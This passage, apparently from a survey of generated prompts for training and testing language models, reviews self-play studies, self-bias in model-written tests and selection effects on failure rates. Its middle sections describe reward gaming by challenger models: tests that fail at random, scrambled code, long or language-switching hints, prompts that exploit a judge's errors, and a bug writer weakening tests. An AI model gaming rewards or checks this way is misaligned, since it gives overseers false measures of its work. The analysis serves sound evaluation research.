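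The bonus clearly spread the questions out, although Mishra measured the spread with the same clusters that the reward used. Its benefit to the solver is less certain. The bonus alone raised the score on a 500-question maths test from 79.60 to 80.46, or about four questions. Starting each new challenger from the latest solver brought it to 81.02. With a bonus weight of 1 instead of 5, the score was 78.32, lower than with no bonus. A small bonus is unlikely to lower the score, so differences of this size may be chance.

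A generator's word choice can also narrow. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both writes coding tasks and solves them. They measured the model's entropy, here its average uncertainty about the next word. Entropy fell during training in both model sizes they tried. It stayed higher when they stopped rewarding the model for the tasks it wrote and trained it only on solving them. They then changed the reward for writing so that it peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. This barely affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

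Entropy is at best an early warning of collapse, because a generator may have high entropy and still write only subtraction problems, some about apples and others about passengers or candles.

### Trivial, unsolvable and ambiguous questions

A generator can also drift in difficulty, producing trivial questions when neither its instructions nor its reward discourages them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model plant bugs in real software and then repair them. When the instructions only asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more from repairing the bugs it made when told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past improvements.

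Unsolvable questions are harder to notice because they can look sophisticated. Li and colleagues print five number-theory questions, one from each round, to show how the challenger's questions grew more complex. Two of the five have no answer. The first-round question asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*, which would be an even number, but a square always has an odd number of divisors. The fifth-round question requires a certain number to leave a prime remainder when divided by any divisor of *n*, but dividing by 1 always leaves 0, which isn't prime. The second-round question sets three conditions on digits, cubes and prime factors, and its answer is 1.

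Mishra's examples from R-Zero include another impossible question, which asks when *xⁿ* + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1, although it never is. Such questions can still earn a reward because R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key, and the solver usually gives some answer even when the question is impossible.

These few examples don't show how common faulty questions are, but the answers do become less accurate. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites R-Zero's finding that the solver's most common answer was correct for 79% of questions in the first round and 63% in the third. The drop could come from harder questions, faulty ones or both.

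A falling pass rate is equally hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tested the solver from the first round on questions from every round, using GPT-4o's answers as the answer key. Its pass rate fell from 55% on the first-round questions to 41% on the fifth-round ones. They conclude that the questions got harder, but a growing share of broken questions would also lower the pass rate.

An ambiguous question can earn R-Zero's full reward by splitting the solver's answers evenly, and it can keep earning that reward as the solver improves. Suppose a challenger writes: "A bus carries 12 passengers. Five get off at the first stop and two at the second. How many?" Half the solver's answers might be 5, the number still on board, and half 7, the number who left. A clear question that splits the answers evenly earns less reward as the solver learns the method, but the bus question can keep splitting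 them because learning can't settle what "how many" refers to.

### Challengers that the solver can't beat

Wei and colleagues analyse this problem in theory. Their solver attempts each bug eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the challenger receives

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic validity checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

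The challenger earns a higher reward for harder bugs, as long as at least one attempt to fix them succeeds. One success in eight attempts earns 0.775 and zero successes earn −0.8, so a challenger that aims for a success rate too close to zero will often get no successes and be penalised. Wei and colleagues calculate that its best target is a true success rate of about 20%.

A *dominant* challenger reaches its target whatever the solver does. Most simply, it can write a test that passes at random 20% of the time. If the rules forbid randomness, the test can compute a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only for certain numbers, with the same effect. If the challenger may not touch the tests, it can hide a random fault in the program and then scramble the whole code so nobody can find it. In each case the challenger gets its best possible reward, and the solver learns nothing.

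A *tunnel-vision* challenger generates sound questions but varies only one thing. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the challenger responds to each improvement in the solver by adding digits until the success rate returns to its target. It could also chain several medium-difficulty problems together and require the solver to get them all right. These questions are really harder, but the challenger has no incentive to generate any other kind.

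Neither strategy appeared in their experiments. They think even a highly capable challenger might not find the dominant strategy if it doesn't understand the game it is in. A challenger can develop tunnel vision without that understanding, and the polynomial questions in R-Zero's largest cluster already resemble the result.

A test generator could do the same by asking an assistant for 10 references, then 20, then 40, until it invents one. The failure would be genuine, but the tester would learn little from 1,000 such prompts beyond how many references it takes before the assistant starts inventing them. A test generator could also approach the dominant strategy by making requests that have no acceptable reply, such as asking for a definite answer when the scoring penalises overconfidence. Every model would fail these requests, and no developer could fix the problem.

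Wei and colleagues conclude that a challenger should never become too good at its task. They recommend basing its questions on large and varied real material, keeping it close to its original instructions, and stopping training before it settles on a single strategy. Their results suggest that these limits would do little harm to the solver, which did almost as well when they removed the reward for difficulty and rewarded the challenger only for valid bugs.

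### Padding, and prompts that fool the judge

A generator can easily exploit length. The simulated users described earlier learned to fool a detector by writing much longer messages, and a prompt generator could likewise confuse a target model by surrounding a simple request with pages of irrelevant detail.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against a related trick in a system for open-ended tasks such as writing and advice. The challenger writes a request and a short hint. The solver first answers without the hint. A program then calculates how much less probable that answer becomes once the solver has seen the hint, and rewards the challenger for the drop. The reasoning is that a hint can change the answer a lot only if the request was hard and the hint supplied something the solver lacked.

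A long hint can shift the probabilities just by being long, so a hint of *L* characters pays a penalty of

0.03 × max(0, (*L* − 200) / 100)

The length penalty takes 0.06 off the reward for a 400-character hint. This is substantial, because the average reward in the half of the data that the researchers kept for training was only about 0.05. The program also averages the change over the words of the answer, so provoking long answers doesn't raise the challenger's reward. Huang and colleagues added the length penalty as a precaution, and their results don't separate its effect from that of the rest of the system.

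A short hint could exploit the same reward. If it told the solver to reply in French, the original English answer would become extremely improbable. The challenger would then earn a large reward for a hint that contains no knowledge, because the reward measures how much the hint changes the solver's response, regardless of whether the response improves. Huang and colleagues train the solver only on the pairs with the smaller changes, which would probably remove such cases from its data, but the challenger would still have received the reward. G-Zero also uses the kind of repetition penalty that failed in R-Zero, since it compares only the wording of requests within one batch.

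When a judge calculates the reward, the generator learns to write prompts that trigger the judge's mistakes. Suppose an assistant gives false information in 5% of its replies about products, and the judge catches every case. The judge also wrongly flags 30% of first-person essays as lies. Before training, only one prompt in 1,000 asks for such an essay, so fewer than one flagged reply in 100 is a false alarm. But essay prompts earn a reward six times as often as product questions, so reinforcement learning makes them more common until almost every flagged reply is a false alarm. Although the judge hasn't changed, its accuracy on ordinary prompts no longer indicates its accuracy on the generator's prompts. A tester therefore has to recheck the judge by hand on a sample of the trained generator's prompts.

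### Comparing the remedies

Two other remedies keep the generator tied to real material. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the challenger a different passage for each question, drawn at random from 20,000 documents on maths and general subjects. The challenger must take both the question and the correct answer from the passage, which the solver never sees. The subject therefore changes between questions, and the answer key doesn't depend on the solver's guesses. The challenger can still ask the same kind of question about every passage, such as one about an exact figure. It can also write a question that makes sense only to someone who has read the passage, which would look hard only because the solver hasn't seen it.

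*D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from real maths questions instead of documents. In each round, it selects questions of medium difficulty for the current solver, and the challenger writes new ones modelled on them. As the solver improves, harder questions replace those it has mastered. The whole process used about 1,400 real questions for the smaller of two Qwen models. However, when Zhang and colleagues had an untrained model write questions from real examples, harder examples led to fewer usable questions.

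R-Zero's reward disappears once its single solver becomes confident, even if it is confidently wrong. Selvendran and Zhang therefore add a reward for disagreement among three solvers (two copies of one Qwen model at different temperatures and a small Llama model). The extra reward is zero if all three give the same answer and highest if all three differ. Ambiguous and impossible questions also make models disagree, so the extra reward does nothing to prevent them and may make them more common. Selvendran and Zhang take the near-zero repetition penalty in their experiment as a sign that disagreement promotes variety. But they used R-Zero's penalty, which fell in Li and colleagues' study while repetition rose.

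The simplest remedy is to stop training the generator. It then can't learn to exploit the reward, but it also can't learn which prompts are hard for the target model.

| Remedy | Main evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past questions (Li and colleagues) | Duplicates fell from 59% to 53%; solver 2.97 points better than without the memory | The same embeddings served for training and for choosing the questions to compare |
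| Bonus for neglected topics (Mishra) | 107 clusters used, against 65 for R-Zero | Gain of 0.86 points on one test, possibly chance |
| Questions from documents (Liu and colleagues) | Average over maths and general tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9 | The gain is for the whole system |
| Questions modelled on real ones (Zhang and colleagues) | Maths average of 51.35, against 46.91 for R-Zero | GPT-5.2 checked the answers used in training |
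| Several solvers (Selvendran and Zhang) | 1.34 points better on competition maths | One round only; 0.60 points worse on easier maths |
| No training of the generator (Chae and colleagues) | Higher entropy | Liu and colleagues' solver improved more slowly with a fixed challenger |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. After three rounds with the same small model, R-Zero averaged 49.07 on seven maths tests in Li and colleagues' paper but 46.91 in Zhang and colleagues'. That 2.16-point difference is bigger than several of the gains in the table.

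Memory has the best support, because two studies that measured variety differently both found that it kept questions more varied. The evidence that documents and real questions prevent collapse is less direct, since it mainly shows that solvers improved. Liu and colleagues report that their system improved much less without documents. Using several solvers has the weakest support. The experiment lasted only one round, while R-Zero declines after the third, and the improved solver appears to have had a round of training that the comparison model did not.

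The questions in all six rows were written to train a solver, and success mostly meant that the solver improved. None of the experiments measured whether a remedy helps a test find more distinct failures, so a tester can use the methods but can't assume the gains will be the same size.

Using memory to penalise repeats should carry over well to testing. It matters even more there than in training, because the target model is fixed and repeats keep earning reward. Comparing solutions is harder to adapt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for tasks that a program can't express, and no Python function captures what makes an assistant flatter a user. A tester could instead have a judge describe in a sentence why the target model failed, then compare those descriptions.

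Testers can also base new prompts on real material, using messages from a chat log instead of maths problems. This would help with realism as well as variety. But the rules about difficulty don't carry over, because a tester may want questions that are too hard to be useful for training.

Using several solvers helps when comparing models, because it prevents the generator from specialising in one model's quirks. But a tester looking for a single model's faults wants to find those quirks, and a generator rewarded for disagreement between the solvers would miss any fault they all share.

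The category search described in the previous section partly tested freezing the generator. It kept its query generator fixed, but the queries still became more alike because the part that was still learning continued to narrow.

### Misuse

A generator that is good at finding a model's failures is also useful to someone who wants to cause them. It can supply new prompts after a developer has blocked the old ones, and prompts that work on one model often work on others. Wei and colleagues raise a similar concern about their bug writer, which learns to plant faults in software and to weaken the tests that would catch them. They call for careful isolation and responsible use. Testers can reduce the risk by limiting access to a trained generator and reporting serious failures to the developer before publishing them. They can also describe the kinds of failure they found without releasing the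 prompts, although this makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

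## What scores on generated prompts show about a model

Even if a generator neither collapses nor exploits its reward, a target model that scores 80% on its prompts might score much lower on prompts that people wrote. Like simulated users, generated prompts might also rank models correctly but overstate how well they all perform.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic, and CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement. CondaQA also includes three edited versions of each passage. In one original passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version he loses the guitar too, which changes the answer to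 whether he could still play it. A model passes a "bundle" only if it answers the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage.

The instructions that crowdworkers had followed produced few valid questions, so the researchers rewrote the instructions over several rounds and added automatic filters. One researcher then checked a larger sample and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP instructions had scored 100% on a sample of 16, so the small sample had overestimated the share of valid questions.

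Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students also compared generated items with human-written ones and chose whichever followed the guidelines better. They preferred the generated version for most kinds of item, though often by small margins. For paraphrased passages, they chose the generated version 32.3% of the time and the human one 19.3%, and called the rest ties. For DROP questions with an added reasoning step, they preferred the human version, by 34.4% to 18.8%. When Gill and colleagues excluded faulty generated items but kept faulty human ones, they found a preference for the generated version in every category.

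Five models then took both versions of each test. The researchers used only generated questions that they considered valid and on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain the results:

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA bundles, human-written | CondaQA bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9% | 52.3% |
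| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2% | 36.4% |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions, but the order of the five models did not change. On CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA percentages seem to come from only about 44 bundles per version, so each has a margin of error of about 15 points, and chance could explain much of the change in order. But all three OpenAI models did better on the bundles that an OpenAI model had written, and the other two did worse, as one would expect if models had an advantage on tests generated by their own family.

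### When a model writes and judges its own test

The advantage that a model gains on a test it wrote or judged itself is called self-bias. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured it in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The average ranks, with 1 as the best, were:

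| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. To measure by how much a model favours itself, one can calculate

self-bias = average rank from the other two models − rank from itself

For Claude, this is (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 − 1.12 = 0.55. Xu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their published values are negative. The measure treats the other models' judgements as correct, although these may be biased too.

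To isolate the bias from writing, the researchers replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations. To isolate the bias from judging, they had the models judge translations of human-written texts:

| Source of self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judging the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

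All three models gained a larger advantage from judging than from writing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both gave more self-bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, judging alone gave more self-bias than doing both, so the biases don't simply add together. The human-written texts also differed from the generated ones, which makes the middle row hard to compare with the others.

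A model that writes its own test can make it easier without intending to cheat. When it writes in Bemba, for example, it can use only the words and constructions it knows, so the test leaves out many that a Bemba speaker would use and the model would mistranslate. The effect is stronger if the model must supply an English translation with each text, because it is unlikely to write a sentence it can't translate. When the researchers added this requirement, the error score for translations of Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the score for Claude's texts fell only from 4.07 to 3.89.

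Self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts. Xu and colleagues attribute it to each model's writing habits, because a model's texts on unrelated topics resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats one word dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation leaves the repetition out. But such omissions gave Gemini only a small advantage, since 90% of its translations of its repetitive Aymara texts kept the repetition, compared with 94% of the other models' translations.

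Self-bias was weaker in languages that the models write well. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it was at most 0.15. In a separate experiment with chat questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost none in English. But GPT's self-bias was 0.21 in English, nearly the same as its 0.22 in Bemba, so testing in English does not fully protect against it.

Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat. The researchers compared the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts with 50 chosen at random. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, self-bias fell from 0.21 to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT, and Claude's small bias disappeared. When the models also judged the translations, Gemini's self-bias fell from 0.34 to 0.25, but GPT's and Claude's hardly changed.

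### Mixing several generators

Self-bias has another source when questions have an answer key. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures self-bias by dividing a model's score on its own test by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtracting the same ratio for a human-written test. If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its ratio is 1.1. If it matches their average on the human-written test, its ratio there is 1, so its self-bias is 0.1. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. Some of the models had probably trained on the human-written tests, which would raise their scores there and make the measured self-bias too low.

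Wrong answer keys accounted for about two thirds of the self-bias in maths and four fifths in language understanding. The choice of subjects and writing style accounted for the rest. The key matters so much because a model that supplies it gets credit for its own mistakes. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the one that supplies the key scores 100% by repeating its own answers. The other matches the key on the 64% of questions that both get right, and on at most another 4% where both give the same wrong answer.

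Silencer, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, has several models write the test together:

1. *Subjects.* Each generator lists topics and other attributes for the questions. Every generator then draws on all the lists.
2. *Wording.* A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. *Answers.* All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it sees their answers and reasoning, and can correct its key.
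4. *Weighting.* A program combines the generators' tests, at first in equal shares. It then gives a larger share to each generator whose test produces scores similar to those on the combined test, and repeats this until the shares settle.

Across three subjects and two methods of writing questions, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method processes about 30% more text, which adds to the cost.

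Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining tests written by different models. With questions from BenchMaker, the generator with the ten quality criteria described earlier, the first three steps lowered self-bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it to 0.014. Dilution would have roughly this effect. The experiments used three to seven generators, and if five models each write an equal share of the questions, only a fifth of the questions a model answers are its own, which would reduce 0.100 to 0.020.

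A tester can therefore get most of the benefit by mixing questions from several models. But mixing doesn't correct mistakes that all the models make, and the weighting may even favour these shared mistakes, because it rewards agreement with the group. According to a judge model, Silencer raised the share of correct answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so a test with almost no self-bias can still have a wrong key for about one question in ten.

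### Where generated and human-written tests agree

Some studies find little or no self-bias. *DevBench* (2026) compares 684 coding problems from each of three models and reports no significant advantage for models from the same family as the generator. In *UniCode* (2025), six models' scores on coding problems from o4-mini correlated at 0.984 with their scores on problems from DeepSeek-R1. R1 did 5 points better on its own problems, but there were only 104 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. In coding, a program can check each solution by running it, so a judge's preference for its own style doesn't affect the score.

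A generator can also take its answers from documents, as AutoBencher's does. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, did this with passages from 12 existing sets of human-written questions. They then checked whether the generated questions ranked models in the same order as the human-written ones. The rank correlations varied widely with the generator:

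| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The scores agreed less well than the rankings. For multiple choice, the correlation between accuracies was 0.74 with the mixed generators and only 0.28 with GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long, detailed questions gave too much help. The human-written CondaQA questions were longer than the generated ones but mostly harder, so length alone doesn't make a question easy.

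The comparison may also overstate the agreement, because a language model had reworded the human questions to make sense without the passage and had written the incorrect options for most of them. The researchers also generated questions from free textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83, and nine of the 120 questions they checked by hand were faulty.

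A generated test can rank models well even if its scores are far too high. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) had language models write documents for testing how well software sorts library material by subject. He ranked 24 or 25 embedding models on four kinds of task, and the rankings correlated at 0.77 to 0.95 with rankings from two human-written collections. But a simple classifier trained and tested on the generated documents scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.51 and 0.56 on the two human-written collections, partly because generated documents name their own subject about three times as often as passages from books do. Deleting the words that name the subject lowered the scores slightly and barely changed the rankings.

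Results are mixed for retrieval systems, which look up passages in a collection of documents and have a language model answer from them. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, first varied only how the system looked up passages. They compared four settings, which make six pairs, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

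If one of the six pairs comes out in a different order on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The average τ was 0.67 to 0.84 on several measures of answer quality. When the researchers compared five language models with the same retrieval settings, τ was often low and sometimes negative. Both experiments are small, and reversing the order of one pair of retrieval settings changes τ by 0.33.

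van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the form of the questions matters more when different models write the answers. One human-written question asks how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year. A generated one asks which award an actor won at a particular festival. Models may differ in how they handle the ambiguity of the first question, while the second gives them little room to differ. GPT-4o also wrote the generated questions and was one of the models compared, so self-bias could have affected the order.

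These studies probably differ in large part because the gaps between the models they compared differ in size. A model that gains 3 points from writing the test will still rank below a model that is 20 points better, but above one that is 2 points better. Majurski and Matuszek compared models ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4.1, which are easy to rank. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and Claude agreed on the order of three weaker models, even though each put itself first among the leading three. Bommarito saw the same effect when he compared rankings on two of his own tasks. The correlation was 0.45 for the first nine models he ran, which were all small, and 0.82 for all 24. A high rank correlation over a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a test can separate two leading models.

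Self-bias also depended on where the answers came from. It was small when the correct answer came from a running program or the specification for a document, and large when a model supplied the answer key or judged its own work. Testers comparing closely matched models should therefore get the answers from a source other than a model, and check that the ranking holds on a small set of human-written prompts.

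### From a failing category to a failure rate

A generated test can also reveal a kind of request that a model handles badly. How much this matters to users depends on how often they make such requests. Suppose a search finds a category that has a 40% failure rate and makes up 0.01% of real conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 10 are in the category and four of them fail. A category that has a 1% failure rate but makes up 5% of conversations would produce 50 failures in the same 100,000.

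The share of traffic is an estimate. If a tester found 10 matching conversations in a log of 100,000, the expected number could plausibly be from 5 to 18, so the category might add 2 to 7 failures per 100,000 conversations. The calculation also assumes that the model fails as often on real requests in the category as on generated ones.

The 40% may be too high as well, because the tester noticed this category by searching for the worst one. Imagine 1,000 categories that all have a true failure rate of 10%, each tested with 16 queries, the number that Rahn and colleagues used to judge their final categories. For a single category, the chance of six or more failures is

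Σ C(16, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(16 − k), for k from 6 to 16, or about 0.0033

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 16 queries fail. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 categories shows six or more failures is

1 − (1 − 0.0033)^1000, or about 96%

The tester would then almost certainly report a category that seems to fail at least 37.5% of the time, although it is no worse than the others. If that category made up 0.01% of traffic, the tester would predict about four failures per 100,000 conversations, when the true figure is one.

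In a real search, some categories fail more often than others, so the category with the highest measured failure rate is usually worse than average, but its measured rate still tends to be too high. The tester can correct this by writing new queries for the category and counting only those. With 200 new queries and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would usually fall between 6% and 14%. Rerunning the original 16 queries is not enough, because they may be unusually hard examples of the category.

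### Prompts chosen to defeat one model

Selecting prompts that one model fails can also bias comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each pass 80% of 1,000 prompts and make their mistakes independently. To make the test harder, a tester keeps only the 200 prompts that A fails. On these, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, although the two models are equally good.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four existing tests. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all the models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering,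 but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing gives about 33%.

Filtering questions with a model's own representation hurt that model most. Almost every model lost several places in the ranking this way, and none gained any. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to another, partly because of noise, as the scores had moved so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. The filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended more on disputed answers.

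Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue more generally that building a test from prompts that current models fail guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities the test is supposed to measure.

Prompts written to make a model fail can still reveal real faults. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote questions that a model would get wrong but another person would get right. Even without special expertise, they were good at finding the model's weaknesses. If other people confirm the correct answer, the model has made a real mistake that its developer can learn from, however the writer chose the question.

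This reply supports using such prompts to find faults, but doesn't make them fair for comparing models. For a fairer comparison, the tester can choose the same number of prompts against each model and give all of them to every model. In the earlier example, A and B would both score about 40%. If A passed 90% of ordinary prompts and B passed 80%, they would score about 45% and 40%, so the order would be right but the gap would be half as large. Alternatively, the tester can select prompts using models outside the comparison, as SSP-Bench does. Phang and colleagues point out that filtering with several models may reduce the unfairness but would still leave too many disputed questions.

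Readers can judge a score on generated prompts only if the tester publishes how it came about:

- *Models involved.* The report should name the models that wrote the prompts, supplied the answers and judged the replies, and note any that are related to the models under test.
- *Selection.* It should say which models the tester used to choose prompts, how many prompts or categories the search tried, and how many it discarded.
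- *Retest.* It should give the score on new prompts separately from the score during the search.
- *Faults.* It should give the share of invalid prompts that people found, both in a random sample and among the prompts that models failed.
- *Frequency.* It should estimate how often users send such prompts, or say that nobody has measured this.

In the example with 1,000 categories, the tester might report that the model failed on six of 16 queries in the worst category during the search and on 21 of 200 new queries from that category.
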